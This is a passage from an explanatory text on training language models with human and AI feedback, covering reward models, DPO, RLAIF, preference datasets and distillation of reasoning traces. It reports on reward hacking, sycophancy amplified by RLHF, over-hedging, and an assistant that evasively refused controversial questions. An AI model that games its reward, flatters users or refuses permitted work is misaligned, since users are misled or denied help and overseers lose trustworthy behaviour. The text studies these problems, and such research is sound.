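The remaining explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well under some simple rule. DPO doesn't restrict its search this way and must learn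 the harder skill of writing summaries directly from the same pairs.

This explanation is testable, because it implies that the advantage should vanish where checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries of only two words, which take hardly any planning, and the online version gained about one point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for words shared in the same order with a reference summary. Online training gained nothing in that test, where a checker would need to know the reference and anyone who knows it can write it down.

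The evidence is persuasive for summarization, but it comes from one task and one family of models, and models acted as the judges. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. The explanation fits the earlier results on LLaMA, where 42,000 more of the teacher's answers brought no improvement and 10,000 human judgements brought 11 points. Those results suggest that an imitator with money left would gain more from buying judgements of the student's answers than more answers from the teacher.

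### What feedback costs and what it gets wrong

Human judgements are expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid about 30 cents per pair for short single answers, and at that price Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $425,000. Computation is a smaller problem, since RLHF on the largest GPT-3 took about twelve times as much as SFT but less than 2% of what pretraining took.

The labels are also unreliable when two answers are close in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs where they found one answer significantly better. When they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, agreement fell to 55%, which is close to chance. As models improve, more pairs are likely to be this close.

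A reward model learns the labelers' mistakes as well as their good judgement. If 60% of the labelers believed that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, the exact solution in the earlier example would make the false answer about 115 times as likely as the true one. By the same arithmetic, if people choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, training can make the model flatter them almost always. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026), cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026), studies this problem.

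Instructions to labelers can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The labelers were also mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and usually only one labeler judged each comparison.

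Length is the easiest fault to measure. The imitation model of Dubois and colleagues wrote 278 characters on average. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it further. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the imitation model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model numbered and explained each one. Many users would find the second answer more useful, so the extra length is not all padding. But the study doesn't establish how much of the 11-point gain came from length alone.

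Optimizing a model more strongly against the reward model eventually makes its answers worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. In the same study, people's approval rose with the reward model's score up to a point, then fell while the score kept rising. The researchers attribute this partly to human labelers being inconsistent, which makes the reward model less accurate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that a model may lose calibration. A base model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, but they may no longer do so after RLHF.

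### Learning a reward from examples alone

Some researchers try to get the benefits of a reward model without paying people to compare answers. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. A developer can then use that reward to train a model on its own answers, as in RLHF.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes a method of this kind called PARED. It reduces each answer to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. If $D$ is the probability it gives that an answer is a demonstration, the reward is $\log D$. An answer with $D = 0.8$ gets a reward of −0.22, and one with $D = 0.2$ gets −1.61. As the model improves,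 the classifier trains again on the model's latest answers, so a trick that once raised the reward may stop working.

The team tested PARED on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with 4,000 demonstrations written for adults or for children. The percentages below show how often a model judge preferred each version to the original, leaving out ties.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
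| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| SFT, then DPO with demonstrations preferred to the model's own answers | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

The model evidently had more to learn from the demonstrations after SFT. Maximizing the two quality scores directly made the model worse than SFT alone, so having another model rate the answers can't by itself explain the gain. The lead over DPO is less certain because the margins of error overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED after SFT reached 65.5%, compared with 57.9% for SFT.

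Swamy and colleagues offer a reason why the form of the reward may matter here. They proved that one method of this type, which treats each demonstration as preferred to the model's own answer, makes the same updates as SFT on average when its loss is linear. That proof doesn't cover PARED, and its eight numbers limit it to a simple rule. Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the value of reward models would then apply to demonstrations as well as comparisons.

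Despite the paper's title, the experiment imitates another AI model. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and a Gemma model scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had also already been through post-training. Human preferences could have entered through any of these models, so the result shows that a developer can do without new comparisons, but not whether the method would work if nobody had ever collected any. The reward also favours answers that resemble the demonstrations, so the student has less room to surpass its teacher than it would with labelers who could prefer better answers.

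## Taking preferences from a stronger model instead of people

A developer who can't afford to have people compare answers can have a strong language model do it. The developer collects several answers to each prompt, from the student or from a mix of models, and the strong model ranks or scores them. These judgements then replace human preferences in reinforcement learning or DPO. Because the student learns from its teacher's judgements instead of its text, it could in principle learn to write better answers than the teacher does.

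### Where the method came from

Researchers at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*. Their earlier assistant, trained on human feedback, often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Changing this behavior with human feedback would have required new labels. The team instead wrote roughly ten principles and had a model apply them.

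Training started from an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. The team gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticize and rewrite each answer according to one of the principles. In one example, the assistant recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticized that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against the break-in. The team ran SFT on the revised answers and had the resulting model write pairs of new answers. A model then picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The team fitted a single reward model to these choices and to human labels for helpfulness.

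Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels' source. The team told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier labelers had rewarded evasion. The new assistant may have won partly because the principles used to train it matched the new instructions better than the earlier human labels did.

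### The DPO loss

Many developers now train on such pairs with DPO, which follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. That solution links the probabilities of two answers to their rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this also works in reverse. Any language model $\pi$ implies a difference in reward between two answers, so a developer can fit the language model to the preferences without a separate reward model. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

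$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability of the judge's choice under the model's implied reward. With a smaller $\beta$, the model must move further from its starting point to reach the same probability.

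At the start both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes every token of a 300-token preferred answer 5% more likely and every token of an equally long rejected answer 5% less likely. The logarithms then differ by about 30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket is about 3 and the loss falls to 0.05.

Each update is weighted by the probability that the model gives to the opposite verdict, so updates are larger when the implied reward is more wrong. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.05 after the change just described. If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, so it can fall even when the preferred answer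 becomes less likely, provided the rejected one declines more.

Ideally, the reference model should generate the answers in each pair. When they come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend running SFT on the preferred answers first, to bring the reference model closer to the data. Student models trained on AI feedback often need this step because public datasets contain other models' answers. Apart from this step, replacing a human labeler with GPT-4 changes only which answer is used as $y_w$.

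### Human and model labels on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared the two kinds of label more fairly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used public datasets in which people had already compared pairs of answers. They trained two students, both the smallest version of PaLM 2, one on the human labels and the other on labels from PaLM 2 Large. To label each pair, they measured the probability that PaLM 2 Large gave to each answer, then repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results.

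Human evaluators then ranked the students' answers to new prompts. The percentages below show how often they preferred the first model named in each row. The corrected figures are estimates of what those percentages would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
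| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The source of the labels made no statistically significant difference on either task. Length accounted for over half of each student's lead over the SFT model on summaries, but for little of it in dialogue. On a third task, evaluators judged whether replies to conversations about harmful topics were harmless. They rated 88% of replies harmless from the student trained with model labels, 76% from the one trained with human labels and 64% from the SFT model.

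PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs, compared with an estimated 73 to 77% agreement between people. But Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs where the human labeler was confident, so this doesn't show that the model judged summaries as well as a person would. Smaller versions of PaLM 2 agreed with people less often, the middle one 74% of the time and the smallest 63%.

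The tie between the students is surprising, because the reward model fitted to PaLM 2's labels predicted human preferences less well than the one fitted to human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue). Random errors in the labels may do little harm, however. Suppose people prefer answer A with probability $p$, and the judge would choose as they do except that it reverses a random share $e$ of its verdicts. It then picks A with probability

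$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 70% and $e$ is 20%, the result is 62%. The gap between the two answers shrinks, but A is still preferred more often, and a reward model will learn that from enough pairs. Errors that all point the same way, such as a bias toward long answers, don't average out.

Lee and colleagues also tried weaker judges. When the judge was a PaLM 2 of the same size as the student, people preferred the student's summaries to those of the SFT model in 68% of comparisons. They then dropped the reward model and had the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, which raised the figure to 74%, or 65% after the correction for length. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the student started as the same model, and the student still won 66% of comparisons with its original version without a stronger teacher. This fits the explanation by Swamy and colleagues that checking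 an answer is often easier than writing one.

### GPT-4's ratings in open datasets

Open developers had little preference data in 2023. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a large public preference dataset, using GPT-4 as the judge. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six datasets. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4, and had each write an answer.

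GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written scale and had to explain each score. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs, almost three times as many as the largest human comparison set the team listed. The team chose several sizes of model from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise a reward model could have learned to recognize style instead of quality.

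Cui and colleagues tested the ratings by training reward models on them and measuring how often the models agreed with people. The first column below is for a reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores, and the second is for one also trained on three human preference datasets.

| Human test set | GPT-4's scores only | With human data added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
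| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Adding the human data improved results by four to seven points on the first three sets, but that data came from the same collections as those sets. On WebGPT, which neither model had trained on, it improved results by 0.1 points. GPT-4's scores apparently captured preferences that many people share, while the human labels mainly added information specific to each collection.

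*Zephyr* (2023) combined imitation and AI feedback by tuning the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on dialogues from GPT-3.5, then running DPO on UltraFeedback. In one published example, a user asked the model to roast them. After SFT, it joked about their taste in music and the burnt chicken they had brought to a potluck. After DPO, it offered "constructive criticism" and advised them to practise active listening, which was more polite but wasn't a roast. This may be partly because none of the four criteria GPT-4 used to rate answers rewards humour, though one example can't establish that.

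The Allen Institute for AI used a similar recipe for Tülu 3 in 2024. GPT-4o rated answers on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the institute trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 in 2025, it used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one to write the rejected answers, without a judge rating each pair.

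Training on these datasets can teach the student to copy stronger models' answers as well as their judgements. UltraFeedback drew four models at random from 17 to answer each prompt, so GPT-4 wrote one of the answers for about 24% of prompts, and at least one of GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard contributed to about 58%. When such an answer is preferred, DPO pushes the student towards a stronger model's text, much as imitation would.

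### Are the judgements or the answers responsible?

In recipes like Zephyr's, the teacher also changes between training stages. The student first copied answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's judgements, so its improvement in the second stage might show the value of judgements, or only that GPT-4 is a better teacher than GPT-3.5.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They trained a range of base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, on the same ShareGPT prompts. They trained one version of each model on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. They trained a second on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then, through DPO, on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers to the other 90%. They trained a third on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts,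 with no preference training. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval.

AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, although the smallest Llama gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the judgements, the preference stage added little or nothing. The team found the same pattern with Claude as the teacher and judge. They concluded that the apparent gain from AI feedback had come almost entirely from using a weaker model for the answers than for the judgements.

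The team had tried to give AI feedback an advantage by using the same judge, with the same instructions, in training and evaluation, so DPO was optimizing almost exactly what the test measured. But the test may also have favoured imitation, since a model trained on GPT-4's answers writes like GPT-4, and judges may prefer their own style. The repeat with Claude has the same weakness, because Claude graded models trained on its own answers. Human evaluators would have made the result more convincing.

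#### Why imitation can win

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified example in which 100 possible answers to a question are ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th and the student's around the 40th. SFT on the teacher's answers moves the student directly to around the 80th, although some of its answers will be much worse. AI feedback instead compares pairs of the student's own answers. Even a perfect judge can only pick the better of two mediocre answers, so the student improves without reaching the teacher's level.

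In theory, a lower $\beta$ would let the student move further. But the reward model was trained on hardly any answers near the 80th place, so its scores there are unreliable, and stronger optimization would exploit its errors.

This account fits some of the team's evidence better than the rest. In one test, the team swapped the preference data of two students. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. If poor answers in the data were the main obstacle, the swap should have hurt Mistral and helped Llama more than it did. The base model evidently mattered more than which student's answers were in the data. Also, unlike in the simplified example, one answer in each real pair usually came from GPT-3.5.

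The team used DPO for most of the study, so an online method might have done better. In a smaller test with PPO, the best run gained 3.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 14.4 for DPO. The PPO run ended about 20 points below SFT on GPT-4's answers. The researchers suspect that PPO did worse because their computing budget was limited.

#### When AI feedback should win

The explanation fails if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher typically does. Preference training can then make those answers common, whereas SFT would keep training the student to imitate the teacher's typical answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect AI feedback to work when the answers in the data are varied enough to include excellent ones and the judge can recognize them. In their experiments, AI feedback clearly beat SFT only when the base model was strong and the judge was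 better than the model that had written the SFT answers.

A laboratory with the best available model has no stronger model to imitate. It can still have its own model judge answers, as Lee and colleagues did when they used the same model as judge and student.

The result also doesn't carry over to human feedback. GPT-4 can write an excellent answer as easily as it can choose one, but people, like Meta's annotators for Llama 2, can often recognize a better answer than they could write. Human demonstrations are therefore often worse than the answers people prefer, so preference training has more room to improve the model.

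This also qualifies the lesson from AlpacaFarm that human judgements help a student more than extra answers from its teacher. Those extra answers all came from text-davinci-003. A developer who can switch to a much better teacher may improve the student more by training it on the new teacher's answers than by using human judgements.

### A small model as the judge

The judge doesn't have to be a leading model if it has learned the task. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. They took 100,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, trained OPT-125M on half of them with SFT and DPO, and used its implicit reward to label the other half. They then trained larger students on either these labels or the original human ones.

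The team scored the students' answers with a separate, larger reward model. Students with OPT-125M's labels did slightly better at every size (6.91 against 6.69 for the 13-billion-parameter OPT). When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, the two kinds of student did about equally well. The 1.3-billion-parameter student's score also changed little with the model that supplied the labels: 4.84 with OPT-125M, 4.91 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained in the same way, and 4.52 with GPT-4, which was only prompted for the task.

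OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. When it disagreed, its choice had the higher score 44.3% of the time, so many of the disagreements were not clear mistakes. When a user asked which vegetables were the healthiest, for example, the human labeler preferred a reply that only asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M preferred one that named kale and broccoli. A model trained on thousands of noisy choices learns what they have in common and doesn't reproduce some of the individual errors.

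Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where OPT-125M had contradicted the human label. The student still scored 1.79 points higher than the untuned base model, while training on all of OPT-125M's labels produced a gain of 2.61. Training on the contradicted pairs can improve the student because the procedure includes SFT on the chosen answers, and even the worse of two answers teaches a base model how to reply to a question.

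The result depends heavily on human feedback, because OPT-125M could judge only after learning from 50,000 human comparisons. But it needed far fewer to be useful. With a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 human labels, the student scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 when people labeled all the remaining pairs.

### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, comparing two summaries cost 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a person. The GPT-4 figure covers about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, doubled because each pair is judged in both orders. The human figure is for reading a 304-word comparison at about 11 cents per 50 words, the rate of Google's commercial labelling service. At these rates, the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2 would cost about $940,000 with people and $84,000 with GPT-4. The estimate leaves out the work of training labellers and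 testing prompts for the judge. By Lambert's more recent estimates, human labels cost more than a hundred times as much as model labels.

However, the relevant comparison may be between paying a model to judge answers and paying it to write them. Sharma and colleagues point out that judging can cost more, because the judge has to read both answers. At the GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, a 200-token answer to a 50-token question costs about 1.4 cents, while comparing two such answers in both orders, with 200 tokens of instructions, costs about 3.9 cents. For people, writing costs more than judging. A developer who replaces the people in RLHF with a model and changes nothing else therefore still uses the model to judge rather than write, an arrangement that made sense only because people write slowly.

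### Is human feedback replaced or inherited?

Training a student on GPT-4's preferences requires no new human labels, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with human feedback. The labelers' preferences may reach the student through GPT-4's choices, just as they reach an imitation model through its teacher's answers. *Constitutional AI* used human feedback more directly, since it started with an RLHF model and kept human labels for helpfulness.

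The study by Lee and colleagues is a better test of whether a judge needs such training. Their PaLM 2 judges were instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, and the largest still produced labels about as useful as human ones. *Constitutional AI* also reports an experiment with models that had only been pretrained. On 438 difficult comparisons, larger models were better at identifying the preferable answer, especially when they reasoned first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Pretraining on human-written text apparently teaches a judge much of what it needs to know about good answers.

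The PaLM 2 experiment still used human preferences to choose the judge's prompt. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts on each task and kept the one that agreed best with a few thousand human labels. For summaries, this raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. When they trained a student with each of these two prompts, people preferred the student trained with the better prompt 59% of the time. A small amount of human feedback had a large effect because it determined which prompt the judge used to make all the other labels.

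AI feedback can therefore replace most of the labour of comparing answers, while people still decide what counts as better. They state their criteria in a short, readable form, such as ten written principles or a scoring guide. Lambert describes a recent extension in which a judge scores answers against a rubric, which lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the result. Someone still has to choose the criteria, even if a model drafts them.

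Companies disclose little about how far they have replaced people's preferences with a stronger model's. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 mentions a reward model trained on human preference data, so at least one leading developer of open models still used such data.

### Shared mistakes and lost disagreement

A model judge's mistakes are more consistent than those of a group of human labelers. If one labeler in ten believes a common myth, the other nine will usually outvote them, but a judge that has learned the myth will mislabel every example on the subject and pass the error on to every student trained with it. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify such biases as well as transfer them. GPT-4's tendency to accept wrong solutions to mathematics problems is a particular concern, because the student would learn that wrong solutions are acceptable.

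Human labels don't always produce more accurate summaries. Lee and colleagues noticed cases where the model trained on human labels made up details, such as an age of 20 for a writer who never gave one. The one trained on model labels wrote more run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two, so these patterns may be due to chance.

When a model replaces human raters, disagreement among people is harder to preserve than accuracy. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, no single verdict is correct. Labels from many people record that split, but a model judge that always gives its most likely verdict will select the majority's preference every time, so the data won't show that a minority disagreed.

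A developer can keep some of this information by using the judge's probability as the label. Write $m$ for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. For a pair in which the judge gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. With $p$ at 60%, training stops pushing once $m$ reaches 0.41. With an ordinary label it would continue to push the two answers apart.

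Zhang, Zhou and Cai developed a method on this principle in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). They first fitted a separate preference model to existing comparisons, then passed its probabilities to the student. The student performed about as well as with iterative DPO, in which it repeatedly writes new answers for the preference model to rank, and training took about 42% less time. They aimed to reduce noise and make training more efficient, and didn't test whether the student represents minority views.

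It would probably not represent them well. As in the earlier example of two opening lines for a story, a 60% preference with $\beta$ at 0.1 still gives the majority's choice nearly all the probability. Two answers that started out equally likely would end up at 60% and 40% only with $\beta$ at 1. The judge's probability also may not match the share of people who agree. When Tao and Li asked GPT-4 the same question ten times, its verdicts varied more on pairs where OPT-125M and the human labeler had disagreed. That variation may mean the two answers were about equally good, rather than that people wanted different things.

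Many researchers are now trying to combine the two kinds of label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the judge's preferences as a proxy for human ones and describes work on correcting plentiful but biased model labels with a small amount of good human data. Simply pooling the labels may not improve on human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the student beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. They suggest training with model labels first and then having people compare the improved student's answers. For medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm, they still regard preferences from trained human experts as the gold standard.

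## Copying a teacher's reasoning

A teacher can write out its working as well as its answer, and a student can train on both. Suppose a competition problem has the answer 12. An example that contains only "12" teaches the student what to say to that one question. If the example includes the working, most of its tokens belong to steps that the student could use again elsewhere. For a question $x$, a reasoning trace $r$ (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) and an answer $a$, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

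$$-\log p(r, a \mid x) = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

Once the reasoning steps have reached 12, the answer is easy to predict, so nearly all of the training goes into the steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, includes a trace for such a problem. The task is to find the $n$ for which the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is a whole number. R1 reduces the minimum to $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, then rechecks the derivation because the result looks suspiciously simple. It sets the root equal to a whole number $m$ and rewrites the equation as $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. Since 289 is 17 squared, the factors must be 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. The second pair would make $n$ zero, and the first gives $n = 12$. A student model can reuse the factoring trick on other problems and also learn how to check a doubtful step, which a finished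 answer rarely shows.

Soon after the first imitation models appeared, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft trained a model called Orca on explanations. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to justify their answers or think step by step, then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about five million replies from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Orca scored about twice as high as Vicuna-13B on BBH, the set of difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT there. It remained behind ChatGPT on professional and academic exams, and well behind GPT-4 overall. Orca had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna and a stronger teacher for some of them, so we can't tell from their scores how much the explanations contributed.

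### A teacher trained on checkable answers

By 2025 developers could copy from models that reasoned at much greater length. DeepSeek trained its first such model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer against the known one in mathematics and runs its code against tests in programming. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for using the required format. No people compared the model's answers, and DeepSeek used no reward model for this training, to avoid reward hacking. The results that follow therefore usually compare copying with this kind of reinforcement learning rather than with human feedback.

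For each question the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 fail, their rewards don't differ, and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

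R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its reasoning traces grew much longer. The traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and ran SFT on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, which human annotators and another model had rewritten in a clearer style. It then applied reinforcement learning and used the resulting model to write a far larger set of solutions. DeepSeek trained the base model afresh on that set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table shows the scores after each stage. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming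 problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 is the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval.

| Training of DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| SFT on a few thousand traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
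| The same, then reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

These stages amount to a test of copying with the base model held fixed. Training on a few thousand traces closed 70% of the gap between the base model and R1-Zero on AIME. SFT on the larger set closed all of it, and the resulting model scored higher than the one that had written the solutions (78.1% against 74.0%). DeepSeek had removed the wrong solutions, which probably helped, since the student was trained on more accurate work than its teacher normally produced. The same-base experiment by Zhang and colleagues gave a similar result on a much smaller scale. But someone first had to run reinforcement learning to produce such traces.

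### From R1 to small open models

The larger set contained 804,745 samples. To collect the reasoning part, DeepSeek had the model attempt each question several times and kept only correct solutions. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. About 395,000 samples covered mathematics and 211,000 covered code, with some 10,000 each for science and logic. The other 178,000 covered general requests such as writing and translation. Samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

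DeepSeek used this set to tune six open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with two or three passes over the data and no reinforcement learning. It also took the same base model used for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version and trained it with reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
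|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

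Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model came within two points of its teacher on AIME but trailed it by almost nine on GPQA, which demands more scientific knowledge. The contrast was sharper for the smallest student, which easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored 16 points lower on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Lack of knowledge may explain the GPQA result, but so may lack of practice, since science made up little more than 1% of the training data.

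The comparison on the 32-billion-parameter base is a fair test of the two students but not of the methods that trained them, because the distilled student benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already run on a model 20 times its size. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, training R1-Zero cost 202,000 dollars and R1 another 82,000, while producing the SFT data cost 10,000. None of these figures includes pretraining. As with Vicuna, copying looks cheap when someone else has paid to train the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

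In this experiment, the teacher was also DeepSeek's own model, though rivals have accused the company of training on output from theirs. DeepSeek could therefore see every trace in full, choose the questions and check the solutions, whereas the Berkeley team had to use what ChatGPT users had posted.

### How many traces a student needs

Two projects from early 2025 tried to do the same with very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a reasoning trace, and tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the pairs. The first traces came from Google's Gemini, and a later version used R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *LIMO* (2025) used a hand-picked set of about the same size.

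The s1 model got 50% on AIME 2024, and on competition mathematics it beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by up to 27%. Its developers then raised the AIME score to 57% without further training by having a program add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. This made the model continue, which often led it to find a mistake. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain of seven percentage points is about two questions.

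A thousand examples can hardly have taught a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained model, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. s1's scores compare well with the 47% that DeepSeek got by using reinforcement learning on a Qwen model of the same size. However, s1 started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, while DeepSeek started from the base model. The two teams may also have tested their models differently.

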